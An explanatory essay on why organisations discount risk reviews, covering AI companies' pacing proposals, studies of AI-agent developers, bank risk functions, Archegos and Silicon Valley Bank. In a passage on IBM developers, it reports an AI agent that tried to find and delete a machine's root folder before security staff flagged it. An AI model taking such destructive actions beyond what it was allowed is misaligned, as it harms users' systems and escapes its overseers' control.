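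AI can speed up reviews as well. If it cut the review from 4 weeks to 1 and building from 8 to 2, the review would still take a third of the total time. Bouvard and Lee make the same point about banks, where better computers sped up both trading and risk assessment. A firm's willingness to review depends on how long the review takes compared with the time rivals need to find the opportunity, so firms can buy faster review systems and still be no more inclined to use them. Bouvard and Lee suggest governments might subsidise faster reviews, since firms may not invest enough in them on their own.

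Even instant reviews wouldn't always remove the trap, because a review system also has a fixed cost. That cost is worth paying only if the firm expects to trade often enough, and hasty rivals would still use up opportunities faster by accepting the bad ones too.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its own case for common rules on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the post's two principles. The first is that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a company has to show it has enough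 safeguards before it moves past each capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra requirements.

OpenAI argues that careful companies will lose ground unless their rivals follow the same rules. By its own account, its September halt to training and testing its strongest models came "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position is like the firm in the two-firm game that reviews alone and gets a payoff of 1.

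OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means the model gave the actual words a higher probability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

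The post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to one that didn't. In an assurance game, companies would need somebody to check but might manage without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need both checks and penalties.

Perplexity scores may be hard to check. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between companies. The scores also don't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A rival that can't verify the scores gets little assurance from them.

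Faisal also objects that the post gives governments no role. That is a fair criticism of the post, but less so of the company, which in another policy text asks governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. In September OpenAI had also said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares the planned body to the American organisation through which the securities industry regulates brokers. Such a body could do the checking, though its members would include the companies it checks.

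A limit also affects the leading company first. While that company waits at the threshold and works on its safeguards, its rivals can catch up. It therefore has the most to lose by signing, unless it expects to lose its lead anyway or fears the next model more than it fears its rivals.

### Which game are AI companies playing?

Much of what people at these companies say fits an assurance game, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the policy analysts Fist and Khan. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety bars. These statements show that the companies would like everyone to hold back, which is true in both games. Even in a prisoner's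 dilemma, a company would ask for common rules, because it prefers the payoff of 5 when everyone holds back to the payoff of 2 when no one does.

Their actions are stronger evidence, though still ambiguous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and asked Congress for rules on the day OpenAI published its proposal. In both games, a firm that expects its rival to skip review does better by skipping it too. A company that holds back anyway must expect others to follow, or care about something the payoffs don't include. We could tell which game the companies are playing only by seeing what one does when it is sure its rivals are holding back, and no AI company has yet been sure of that.

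Anthropic's chief executive thinks a careful company can change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but describes a "Race to the Top" that counters it. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the two-firm game, this would raise the payoff for reviewing alone. If it rose from 1 to 3, a firm would do better to review even when its rival skipped, and the trap would disappear from the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm could still get 6 by skipping while its rival reviewed.

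Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. In Bouvard and Lee's terms, a leader that shows others how to review may also leave them less time to do it. Whether the good example outweighs the added pressure is an empirical question, and Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruitment.

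The value of being first probably matters most. A company that launches an ordinary feature a month late because of review can still sell it, so it has little reason to skip the review. Being first would be worth much more if the first company to automate AI research could use that lead to build its next model sooner. OpenAI reports that AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, though it says this is not yet AI improving itself. The closer companies believe they are to such a lead, the more their competition resembles the boom in the trading example, where a firm gains by skipping review even when everyone else reviews.

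AI also differs from the trading model in who gets hurt. A trade that is wrong for one bank may suit another, but an AI model that helps criminals break into hospitals is dangerous whichever company releases it. If one company holds back its model and a rival releases a similar one, the careful company loses business and the hospitals are no safer.

Losses to outsiders would also change the game. If each firm's payoff of 2 when both skip review is a gain of 6 minus a loss of 4 that falls on other people, each firm keeps the 6 and prefers both skipping to both reviewing. The firms would then no longer be in a trap, and only someone representing those outsiders would have a reason to make them review.

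A firm's failure can also help its rivals. Bouvard and Lee find that if a failed firm's business passes to its competitors, some firms may review because others don't, hoping to survive and take over that business. An AI company might gain from a rival's embarrassing product failure, but it would be less likely to gain from a disaster that led governments to restrict the whole industry.

The companies calling for rules may well be in an assurance game with one another while they are in a prisoner's dilemma with a rival that wants the lead more than it fears an accident. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree. Amodei rejects a halt to development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A government that doesn't know which game it faces has good reason to prefer enforcement,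 since penalties can work in both games and assurance works in only one. But it can penalise only what its inspectors can measure, and outsiders can't yet check the first measure on offer.

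## Why warnings are discounted: knowledge, proof and ownership

Line staff may ignore a good warning even when no bonus depends on the decision and no rival is close. They usually know the work better than the person warning them. They can't see the accidents that earlier warnings prevented, and the danger may be one that nobody in the organisation is responsible for.

### When the reviewer knows less

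In *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor report on interviews with 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. They found a gap in knowledge between the lines and, in some firms, an imbalance of power, partly because people saw the front line as the "revenue-generating people". Relations weren't always hostile. In many cases colleagues gave the risk managers' views as much weight as the front line's, and ignoring them had consequences. The article doesn't count how many interviewees held each view, so it shows that these attitudes exist in finance but not how common they are.

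A reviewer's knowledge matters because it affects how often his warnings are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers propose 1,000 changes and 20 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who understands the system well warns about 16 of the dangerous changes and 49 of the safe ones, so about one warning in four is right. A reviewer who understands it less well also catches 16, but he warns about 196 safe changes, so only about one warning in 13 is right. If an engineer has received ten of his warnings, there is a 46% chance that all of them were wrong. She will probably stop listening to him, even though he catches as many dangerous changes as the better reviewer.

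Distance from the work can widen the gap between risk staff and the people who build things. The chief risk officer of one retail bank told Kaplan and Mikes that he had inherited a department so independent that it was irrelevant, because it wrote criticisms of the business after the event. He asked its staff, "Where were you, honeybun, when all this happened?" Interviewees in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) often described relations between compliance and project teams as adversarial. Compliance staff seldom took part in development, so project teams had to redefine their plans in slow rounds before they got approval.

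The line's own knowledge has gaps too. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who build AI agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then mapped the causes, consequences and controls for one risk their team had tried to reduce. They were alert to dangers that would spoil the product. Nineteen brought up inaccurate models, for example, because an agent's early mistakes compound as it works. The developers paid much less attention to wider harms such as job losses.

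Nine of the 35 said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, so the developers had to rely on their own judgement. Someone outside the team can help. A cybersecurity team flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every file on the machine. The cybersecurity staff could recognise an attack even though they presumably knew less than the developer about what the agent was for.

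### Accidents that didn't happen

An engineer could learn to trust a reviewer by seeing his warnings come true, but if she heeds a warning, the accident doesn't happen and she never finds out whether it would have.

Suppose a company spends $4 million a year on review, which cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 4% to 2%. Review then saves an average of $10 million a year and is well worth the money. But a company without review still has a 66% chance of getting through ten years with no accident, compared with 82% for a company with it. After ten years without an accident, the accounts of the company with review show $40 million spent and no savings. Nearly one in five companies with review would still have an accident within those ten years, and their managers might well decide that review doesn't work.

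Among a hundred companies with review, about 18 would have an accident, compared with about 34 among a hundred without it. The difference would be clear across that many companies, but a manager who sees only one company's record can't learn it from experience. Kaplan and Mikes note that managers who watch costs find it hard to spend more on risk when nothing appears broken. A former chief risk officer of Infosys, an Indian IT company, told them that everyone does risk management in bad times, and that the test is whether top management supports it in good times.

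The developers at IBM described much the same imbalance. Lee and colleagues wrote of "abstract benefits against tangible costs" and counted how many developers mentioned each obstacle to reducing risks.

| Obstacle to risk work | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Higher engineering costs | 22 |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Worse performance by the agent | 12 |
| Competition with business priorities | 10 |
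| Time pressure | 9 |
| Extra time and computing cost when the agent runs | 6 |
| Different priorities in other teams | 6 |

These figures show how often each subject came up, not how much money or time it took. The engineering work continues after launch, because attackers find new ways to trick an agent and the team has to update its defences. The loss of performance is harder to avoid, since many controls work by removing what makes an agent useful. One developer replaced an adaptable agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Another said that the more the team limited the agent's tools, the less valuable the agent became.

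The developers also had trouble proving that a control worked. Ten struggled to assess risks, and one building a legal product said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because a control relied on the same kind of AI model as the agent it was checking.

Risk work was easier to justify when the risk would harm the company itself. Of the 35 developers, eleven gave priority to risks that could bring legal or financial penalties, and nine to risks that mattered to clients or to current business goals. Uncertainty did not always lead developers to play down a risk. One ranked leaks of confidential data higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. All 35 worked at one company and had already dealt with risks in their products, so developers elsewhere may care less about risk.

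Some of the line's doubts about review remain even after a friendly explanation. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which a governance officer and software developers worked out together what regulation required of their product. One developer came to see governance "less like a necessary evil", but participants still felt that requirements meant mainly for verification did not improve the product's quality.

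### The case for not looking

If an organisation can't see what review prevents, its staff may wonder whether they would do better without it. Hirschman (1967) gives them some support in *The principle of the hiding hand*, where he suggests that people may begin worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties.

Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 and made most of its pulp from local bamboo. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered, which happens once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The managers imported pulp, set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably not have started the project if they had foreseen these problems.

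He reasoned that creativity always comes as a surprise, so people can't count on it when they decide whether to begin a project. Suppose a project will earn 100. Its difficulties would cost 130 to overcome with the methods known at the start, but the staff will later find a way to overcome them for 70. A planner who sees all the difficulties expects to lose 30 and rejects the project. A planner who underestimates them and expects to spend only 60 goes ahead and gains 30.

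Hirschman added that the difficulties should appear late, after people have spent so much money and prestige that they will fight to save the project. Kaplan and Mikes warn about this growing commitment to a plan, and Hirschman conceded that with long projects, people risk spending more money on a failing effort.

The result is different for the overconfident NASA engineers whom Kaplan and Mikes had in mind. Suppose one of them is sure her team will find a way to overcome the difficulties at a cost of 40, but the cheapest way it will find costs 130. She already expects to gain 60, but she will lose 30. Hiding the difficulties from her can only make her keener. Her superiors may not restrain her either. In 1992 NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, said that a project with 20 successes in 20 attempts was too cautious.

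Hirschman concedes much of this in his essay. He wrote that the Hiding Hand is mainly useful for getting people who avoid risk to take some, and that richer countries, where people are used to solving problems, need it less. He called it a crutch and hoped people would soon learn to do without it, because anyone who depends on it is more likely to start projects that fail. His argument therefore supports a manager's case against a risk department mainly when her own team is timid.

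### Testing the Hiding Hand on real projects

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know how confident people were before each project, what they forecast and what happened. They would also need to know how the refused projects would have turned out. If planners are too timid, many of the refused projects would have succeeded, whereas if planners are overconfident, the approved ones will tend to disappoint. Researchers have so far tested only projects that went ahead, because nobody can observe the outcome of one that never began.

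Flyvbjerg published the first statistical test in 2016, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, using records of 2,062 large projects, including railways, bridges and dams, from 104 countries. If Hirschman was right about the typical project, costs should exceed the forecast but benefits should exceed it by more. About 80% of the projects did not fit this pattern. Rail projects cost 40% more than planned on average and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Only 327 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, but the results for that group were similar.

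He also attacks Hirschman's evidence, which came from 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Even the paper mill later failed. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but he didn't tell his readers.

Flyvbjerg's result is strong evidence against the claim that the Hiding Hand is typical, but it doesn't establish that four projects in five were mistakes. Suppose a project is expected to cost 100 and bring in 200, but costs 140 and brings in 180. It counts against Hirschman but still makes 40. Flyvbjerg also measured benefits by use in the first year, when a new railway may not yet have reached its full ridership. Lavagnon Ika, who made this objection, wanted to count costs and benefits over a project's whole life, including unintended ones. Flyvbjerg replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that wider benefits, where they exist, typically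 add only 10% to 20% and rarely make a bad project worthwhile.

Ika's own survey gave the opposite result, but it is much weaker evidence than the project records. He asked World Bank supervisors to recall a project and rate its performance, and found the Hiding Hand in 13% of 161 projects and its harmful opposite in only 3%. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects too favorably. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 on his seven-point scale as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced 57% successes.

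A later study that is harder to dismiss, *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), estimated the costs and benefits of 43 dams over their whole lives. Fourteen went well over budget but were still worth more than they cost, gaining about $11.3 billion in total. Another nine went over budget and were worth less than they cost, losing about $2.3 billion in total.

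Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the gains to the managers' ingenuity, but their figures can't confirm this, because a dam planned with a wide enough margin can survive an overrun without any ingenuity. They also warn that the World Bank probably appraises its projects better than most lenders do, and that results might be worse where appraisal is poor. Their evidence therefore supports accepting that some unknowns remain after a careful examination of the project, but not skipping the examination.

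None of these studies measured the planners' confidence, so Kaplan and Mikes's distinction between timid officials and overconfident engineers is plausible but untested. The largest set of records does suggest that too much optimism is the more common problem among approved projects.

### Confidence, silence and habit

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had reason to worry about overconfidence. In 1999 it lost two missions to Mars. Investigators suspected that a software fault had shut off the second craft's descent rocket too early, dropping the Mars Polar Lander the last 40 metres. To save money, the project had left out equipment to send back data during the descent. It may have accepted that saving because nobody expected the landing to fail, though a tight budget could also explain it. When Gentry Lee set up the laboratory's risk reviews, he made the engineers write down at the start everything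 that could go wrong.

People who do have doubts may keep them to themselves. In groupthink, members of a group go along with a decision the majority has approved, especially under a leader who dislikes being challenged. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wanted pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. He then said nothing at a meeting where the damage was treated as minor. He later explained that he felt too low in the organisation to confront the manager in charge. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

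Staff can also get used to a warning sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and her best-known case is the shuttle Challenger. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, so NASA and its contractor came to accept the damage, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. The run of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if damaged seals had a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster on each flight, ten flights would have a 60% chance of passing without one.

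Kaplan and Mikes point out that in both shuttle disasters, the important information reached people who could have acted on it, but they discussed it and did nothing. Studies of other disasters have found that at least one person in the line organization typically had such information beforehand. So better-informed reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because line managers also discount warnings from their own engineers.

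The right warning is much easier to pick out afterwards. Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied disasters in the 1970s, thought the central difficulty was working out which problems an organisation could prudently ignore, since it can't attend to all of them. Publicising every risk wouldn't settle which ones to ignore. Kaplan and Mikes argue that when people disagree about which risks matter most, making the risks more visible can leave them relying on intuition, and nothing gets done.

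### A risk that belongs to nobody

Even a warning that everyone believes needs somebody to act on it. In the three lines model, the first line owns its risks, but an AI agent may combine a model, tools and data from several teams, each with its own managers. Fifteen of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One called himself "the tech guy" and said regulatory questions were not really his concern. Another found a security hole in a different team's tool, but that team didn't prioritize fixing it, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround.

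A fault can be less likely to be fixed when several teams share responsibility for it than when one person owns it. A single owner who deals with 90% of reported faults leaves one in ten unresolved. Suppose instead that five teams share responsibility, and each acts on only 20% of the reports because it expects another team to step in. If the teams decide independently, nobody acts on about a third of the faults.

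*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found this kind of inaction among product managers who use and develop generative AI. When teams shared accountability without clear definitions or policies, often none of them acted. Managers assumed that somebody was handling responsible use, especially if senior leaders hadn't stressed that every team shared the duty. They saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers", though earlier studies had found that engineers and designers often saw them as the gatekeepers. If an engineer expects the product manager to stop an unsafe feature, but the product manager thinks her job is only to guide the team, neither may stop it.

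Some companies respond by giving the job to responsible AI specialists, but often don't give them the power to do it. *Engaged AI Governance* cites earlier research in which ethics workers had to rely on diplomacy because they lacked formal authority, and took "personal risk" when they pressed their case. In the public-sector study, only one interviewee mentioned a dedicated AI governance body with formal authority.

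For reviewers, the obstacle is often the company itself. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for responsible AI) draws on a large body of research in which leaders resisted people who argued for more responsible technology. Pressure for profit and speed discouraged others from trying, and teams often treated risk paperwork as a compliance exercise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies from six years, found progress but also limited training, uneven support from organisations and a shortage of methods that fit daily work. Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own workplaces, and their managers might describe the same disputes differently.

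A reviewer with no authority and something to lose needs protection to speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies' published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Eight scored 10% or less for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for plans that included safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Commitments to let employees raise concerns varied widely, and xAI scored 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. These scores measure published policies, so an employee at a high-scoring company still can't be sure how her manager will react to a warning.

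## Do risk functions prevent losses or only add delay? The measurements

Managers can't tell from their own company's history whether review prevents accidents, but researchers can compare many companies with stronger and weaker risk functions. The results were favorable for risk staff at banks, but unfavorable for outside reviewers in similar research on software teams.

### Seventy-two American banks

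Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They started with the 100 largest at the end of 2007 and kept those with publicly traded shares, which held 78% of the country's banking assets. From company filings for 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts about each company in each year:

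- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that officer ranked as an executive of the company
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies that year

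They combined these six variables into a risk management index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that chooses the weights so that one score captures as much of the variation in all six as possible. They therefore didn't have to decide for themselves how heavily to weight pay relative to meetings.

The title of chief risk officer would have been a poor measure on its own. Only 40% of the companies had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so by the crisis banks differed only in the officer's rank and pay. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records.

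Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether a higher index went with lower tail risk, which they defined as a company's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly 12 or 13 days. The average fall was 4.7%. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher than others', a fairly typical gap, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When each company was compared with itself in other years, the figure was 13.2%. These differences would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a useful but modest improvement.

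Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with an 89% higher return on assets in those two crisis years. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about that figure, which comes from a simple comparison between companies in an unusual period. The link between a higher index and smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis faded once they allowed more fully for company size.

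Banks with stronger risk functions earned more in the long run, which suggests that those functions did not mostly stop good business. The average return on assets from 1995 to 2010 was 1.07%, and an index score one standard deviation higher went with a return about 0.17 percentage points higher the next year. Higher profits may explain part of this link, since more profitable banks also went on to have stronger risk functions. In ordinary years, the index had no connection with share returns.

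### The problem of cautious banks

A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and make safer loans. A high index and low tail risk would then occur together even if the officer did nothing.

One of Ellul and Yerramilli's own tests suggests this is a real problem. Russia's financial crisis hurt many American banks in 1998. Those with the heaviest losses had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next eleven years, and didn't strengthen them any faster. If banks matched their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most. A bank's attitude to risk seems fairly fixed, and it probably shapes both the loans the bank makes and the staff it hires to question those loans.

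Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of any attitude to risk that never changes. It doesn't help if a new chief executive sells the riskiest loans and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, which predicts a bank's own later index but shouldn't reflect that bank's taste for risk. When they used only the predicted part of the index, a stronger risk function still went with lower tail risk.

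This test would be misleading if banks of similar size had also changed in other ways at the same time, and a 1999 law did let banks enter new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in attitude can't explain all of their result, which seems right.

The index also combines measures of the risk staff with measures of the directors above them. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with the quality of the board's risk committee. Some of the apparent benefit of a risk function may therefore come from an attentive board. The index does not measure how often risk staff stopped or changed a deal, the gap Kaplan and Mikes complained about.

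In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom the chief risk officer reports to, which the index leaves out. In a sample of up to 372 American banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board performed better in the 2007-2008 crisis. A plausible reason is that a chief executive can more easily ignore a subordinate than someone who speaks directly to the board. But a board that insists on hearing from the risk officer probably asks harder questions about everything else too, so this study also can't separate the effect of the risk function from the effect of a bank's general caution.

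### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's loss on Archegos Capital Management is a well-documented example of how a risk function loses an argument, which averages don't show. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, a client that managed the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. Four of the bank's directors and the law firm Paul, Weiss investigated and interviewed more than 80 people for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

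Archegos placed most of its bets through swaps. In a typical swap, a bank bought shares, passed any gains on to Archegos and charged it for any losses. Archegos paid the bank a deposit, called margin, in case it couldn't cover a loss. If Archegos defaulted while the shares were falling, the bank would have to sell them for whatever it could get and would have only the margin to cover its losses.

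Until 2019 the margin on these swaps averaged 20%. Archegos then pointed out that a rival bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if Archegos put down $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the shares rose to $150 million, the margin fell from 7.5% to 5% of their value. The bank could demand more at three days' notice, but the investigators concluded that the business appeared to have no intention of doing so, for fear of alienating the client.

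Two groups of risk staff monitored Archegos. A team inside the business dealt with the client and approved margins, while the credit risk department, an independent second-line group, set limits. One limit applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of cases. Another applied to the estimated loss if share prices in developed markets fell by 30%.

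| Date | Measured risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Crash loss of $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of almost $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss of nearly $500 million in a milder crash | $250 million |

The milder crash in the last row was a concession by the credit risk department. In late August the department insisted that Archegos stop expanding its positions at the existing margins. The business asked the department to judge Archegos by a "Bad Week", in which shares fell by 20%, instead of by the severe crash, and the department agreed. Archegos broke the limit anyway and kept adding large positions.

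In September a credit risk analyst complained in writing to his supervisor that everyone he would trust to "have a backbone" had left the team inside the business, and that a salesperson was running it. The new head had spent 13 years in sales and marketing, had covered Archegos as a client, and had never worked in risk. The supervisor agreed, but when they pressed the team, it said it was making progress.

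A new committee, co-chaired by the investment bank's chief risk officer, discussed Archegos the same month. Credit Suisse had created the committee after a different fund, which had brought in $6.9 million of revenue, defaulted and cost the bank $214 million. The committee set no deadline for bringing Archegos back within its limits and didn't discuss Archegos again for nearly six months.

The credit risk department then began to argue the client's case itself. It supported a temporary increase in the risk a British subsidiary could take, warning that a sudden rise in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". In January 2021 it cut Archegos's credit rating to a grade that normally capped potential exposure at $10 million. In the same review it recommended raising Archegos's limit from $20 million to $50 million, and the investment bank's chief risk officer approved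 the increase. It also doubled the crash limit to $500 million.

The department pushed back again in February, suggesting that the bank demand another $1 billion of margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and asked for $750 million. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of it spare margin the bank already held. Around then, the bank's software engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the team inside the business gave this figure to the credit risk department. He had an analyst draft less strict rules that would require about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored them.

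On 8 March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos hadn't made progress by the middle of the following week. Instead, between 11 and 19 March, the bank returned $2.4 billion of margin at Archegos's request, with the approval of both groups of risk staff. The shares began to fall on 22 March and Archegos defaulted on the 26th. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer couldn't recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of the 24th.

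Fear of losing the client to a rival explains many of these decisions, but not all. Of the 94 managing directors who worked in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021. The analyst in the business who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients. Both the business and the risk function had also stopped trusting the figures for potential exposure after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020, so they discounted breaches that turned out to matter.

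The bank's risk staff measured the danger well enough, but they lacked the will or the power to make anyone act on it. The bank had limits, two groups of risk staff and a special committee, and it still lost $5.5 billion, so someone who thinks risk departments are useless could fairly cite this case. If the bank had collected the extra $3 billion in February, it might have more than halved its loss, provided that Archegos had paid instead of leaving or defaulting sooner. Archegos claimed at the time to have $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin.

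The bank commissioned this investigation itself, and *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* criticizes it for largely validating the bank's initial response. But British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the business was run. The bank removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*.

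### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Its chief risk officer had stopped doing the job in April 2022 and her successor didn't take over until December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The bank's troubles began before the vacancy, so its failure isn't a clean test of going without a chief risk officer.

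Customers could withdraw their deposits at short notice, but the bank had invested the money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. In its 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month the risk officer stepped aside, managers dealt with the breach by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could find enough cash in a crisis, and managers again switched to less conservative assumptions. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them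 to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

The limits had failed to restrain the bank for about five years before its chief risk officer left, though a risk officer might have objected to the new assumptions. She had answered directly to a board-level risk committee, which was responsible for hiring and dismissing her (Fortune, 2023). Banks with that kind of reporting line did well in Aebi and colleagues' study. One of the bank's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. A single bank can't refute an average over hundreds, but this case shows that access to the board isn't enough if the directors don't act.

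### Bad luck or bad risk management

Stulz warns against judging risk management by a bad outcome alone. His 2008 article lists what would count as a failure. Staff can measure a known risk badly or miss a risk altogether. They can fail to tell senior managers about a risk, to monitor it, or to keep it within the limits those managers chose. They can also use a measure that doesn't suit the firm's purpose. Stulz calls a loss bad luck if staff made none of these mistakes and the people in charge knowingly accepted a worthwhile risk.

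The Archegos loss wasn't bad luck in this sense, because nobody enforced the limits that existed and the news didn't reach the top of the bank until two days before the default. Nobody with the authority to accept a possible loss of billions had weighed it against what the client was worth to the bank. If the board had seen the figures and accepted the risk, its decision might still have been foolish, but the board would have been at fault.

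Silicon Valley Bank is harder to classify. Its managers chose short-run profits over protection against rising rates, and Stulz would leave that choice to them and the board. But the Federal Reserve also found that management hadn't given the full board adequate information about the risks, and directors can't knowingly accept a risk that their figures don't show.

Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk can't distinguish bad management from bad luck, because a bank's share price falls after either. Averaging over many banks and years removes some of the effect of luck, but it removes less in a crisis that hits every bank at once.

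### Outside approval of software changes

The line's best evidence comes from software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed almost 1,000 people who build and run software. Most were engineers or managers, about half were in North America, and 38% worked in the technology industry. DORA sorted them into four groups by how quickly and reliably they delivered software.

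| Typical answer | Elite group (20%) | Low group (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a fault | Less than an hour | One week to a month |
| Changes that harm the service and need a fix | 0-15% | 46-60% |

DORA found that people whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. It also tested for a link between formal approval and a lower failure rate and found no evidence of one, although such boards are usually defended as making releases safer. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who led this research in its early years, had already reported in their book *Accelerate* that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and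 had no correlation with the failure rate, and they called it worse than having no approval process at all.

The figure of 2.6 sounds more dramatic than it is. Suppose half the respondents needed outside approval. For the low group to make up 12% of all respondents, it would have to contain about 17% of those who needed approval and 7% of those who didn't. About five out of six people who needed approval would still be outside the low group.

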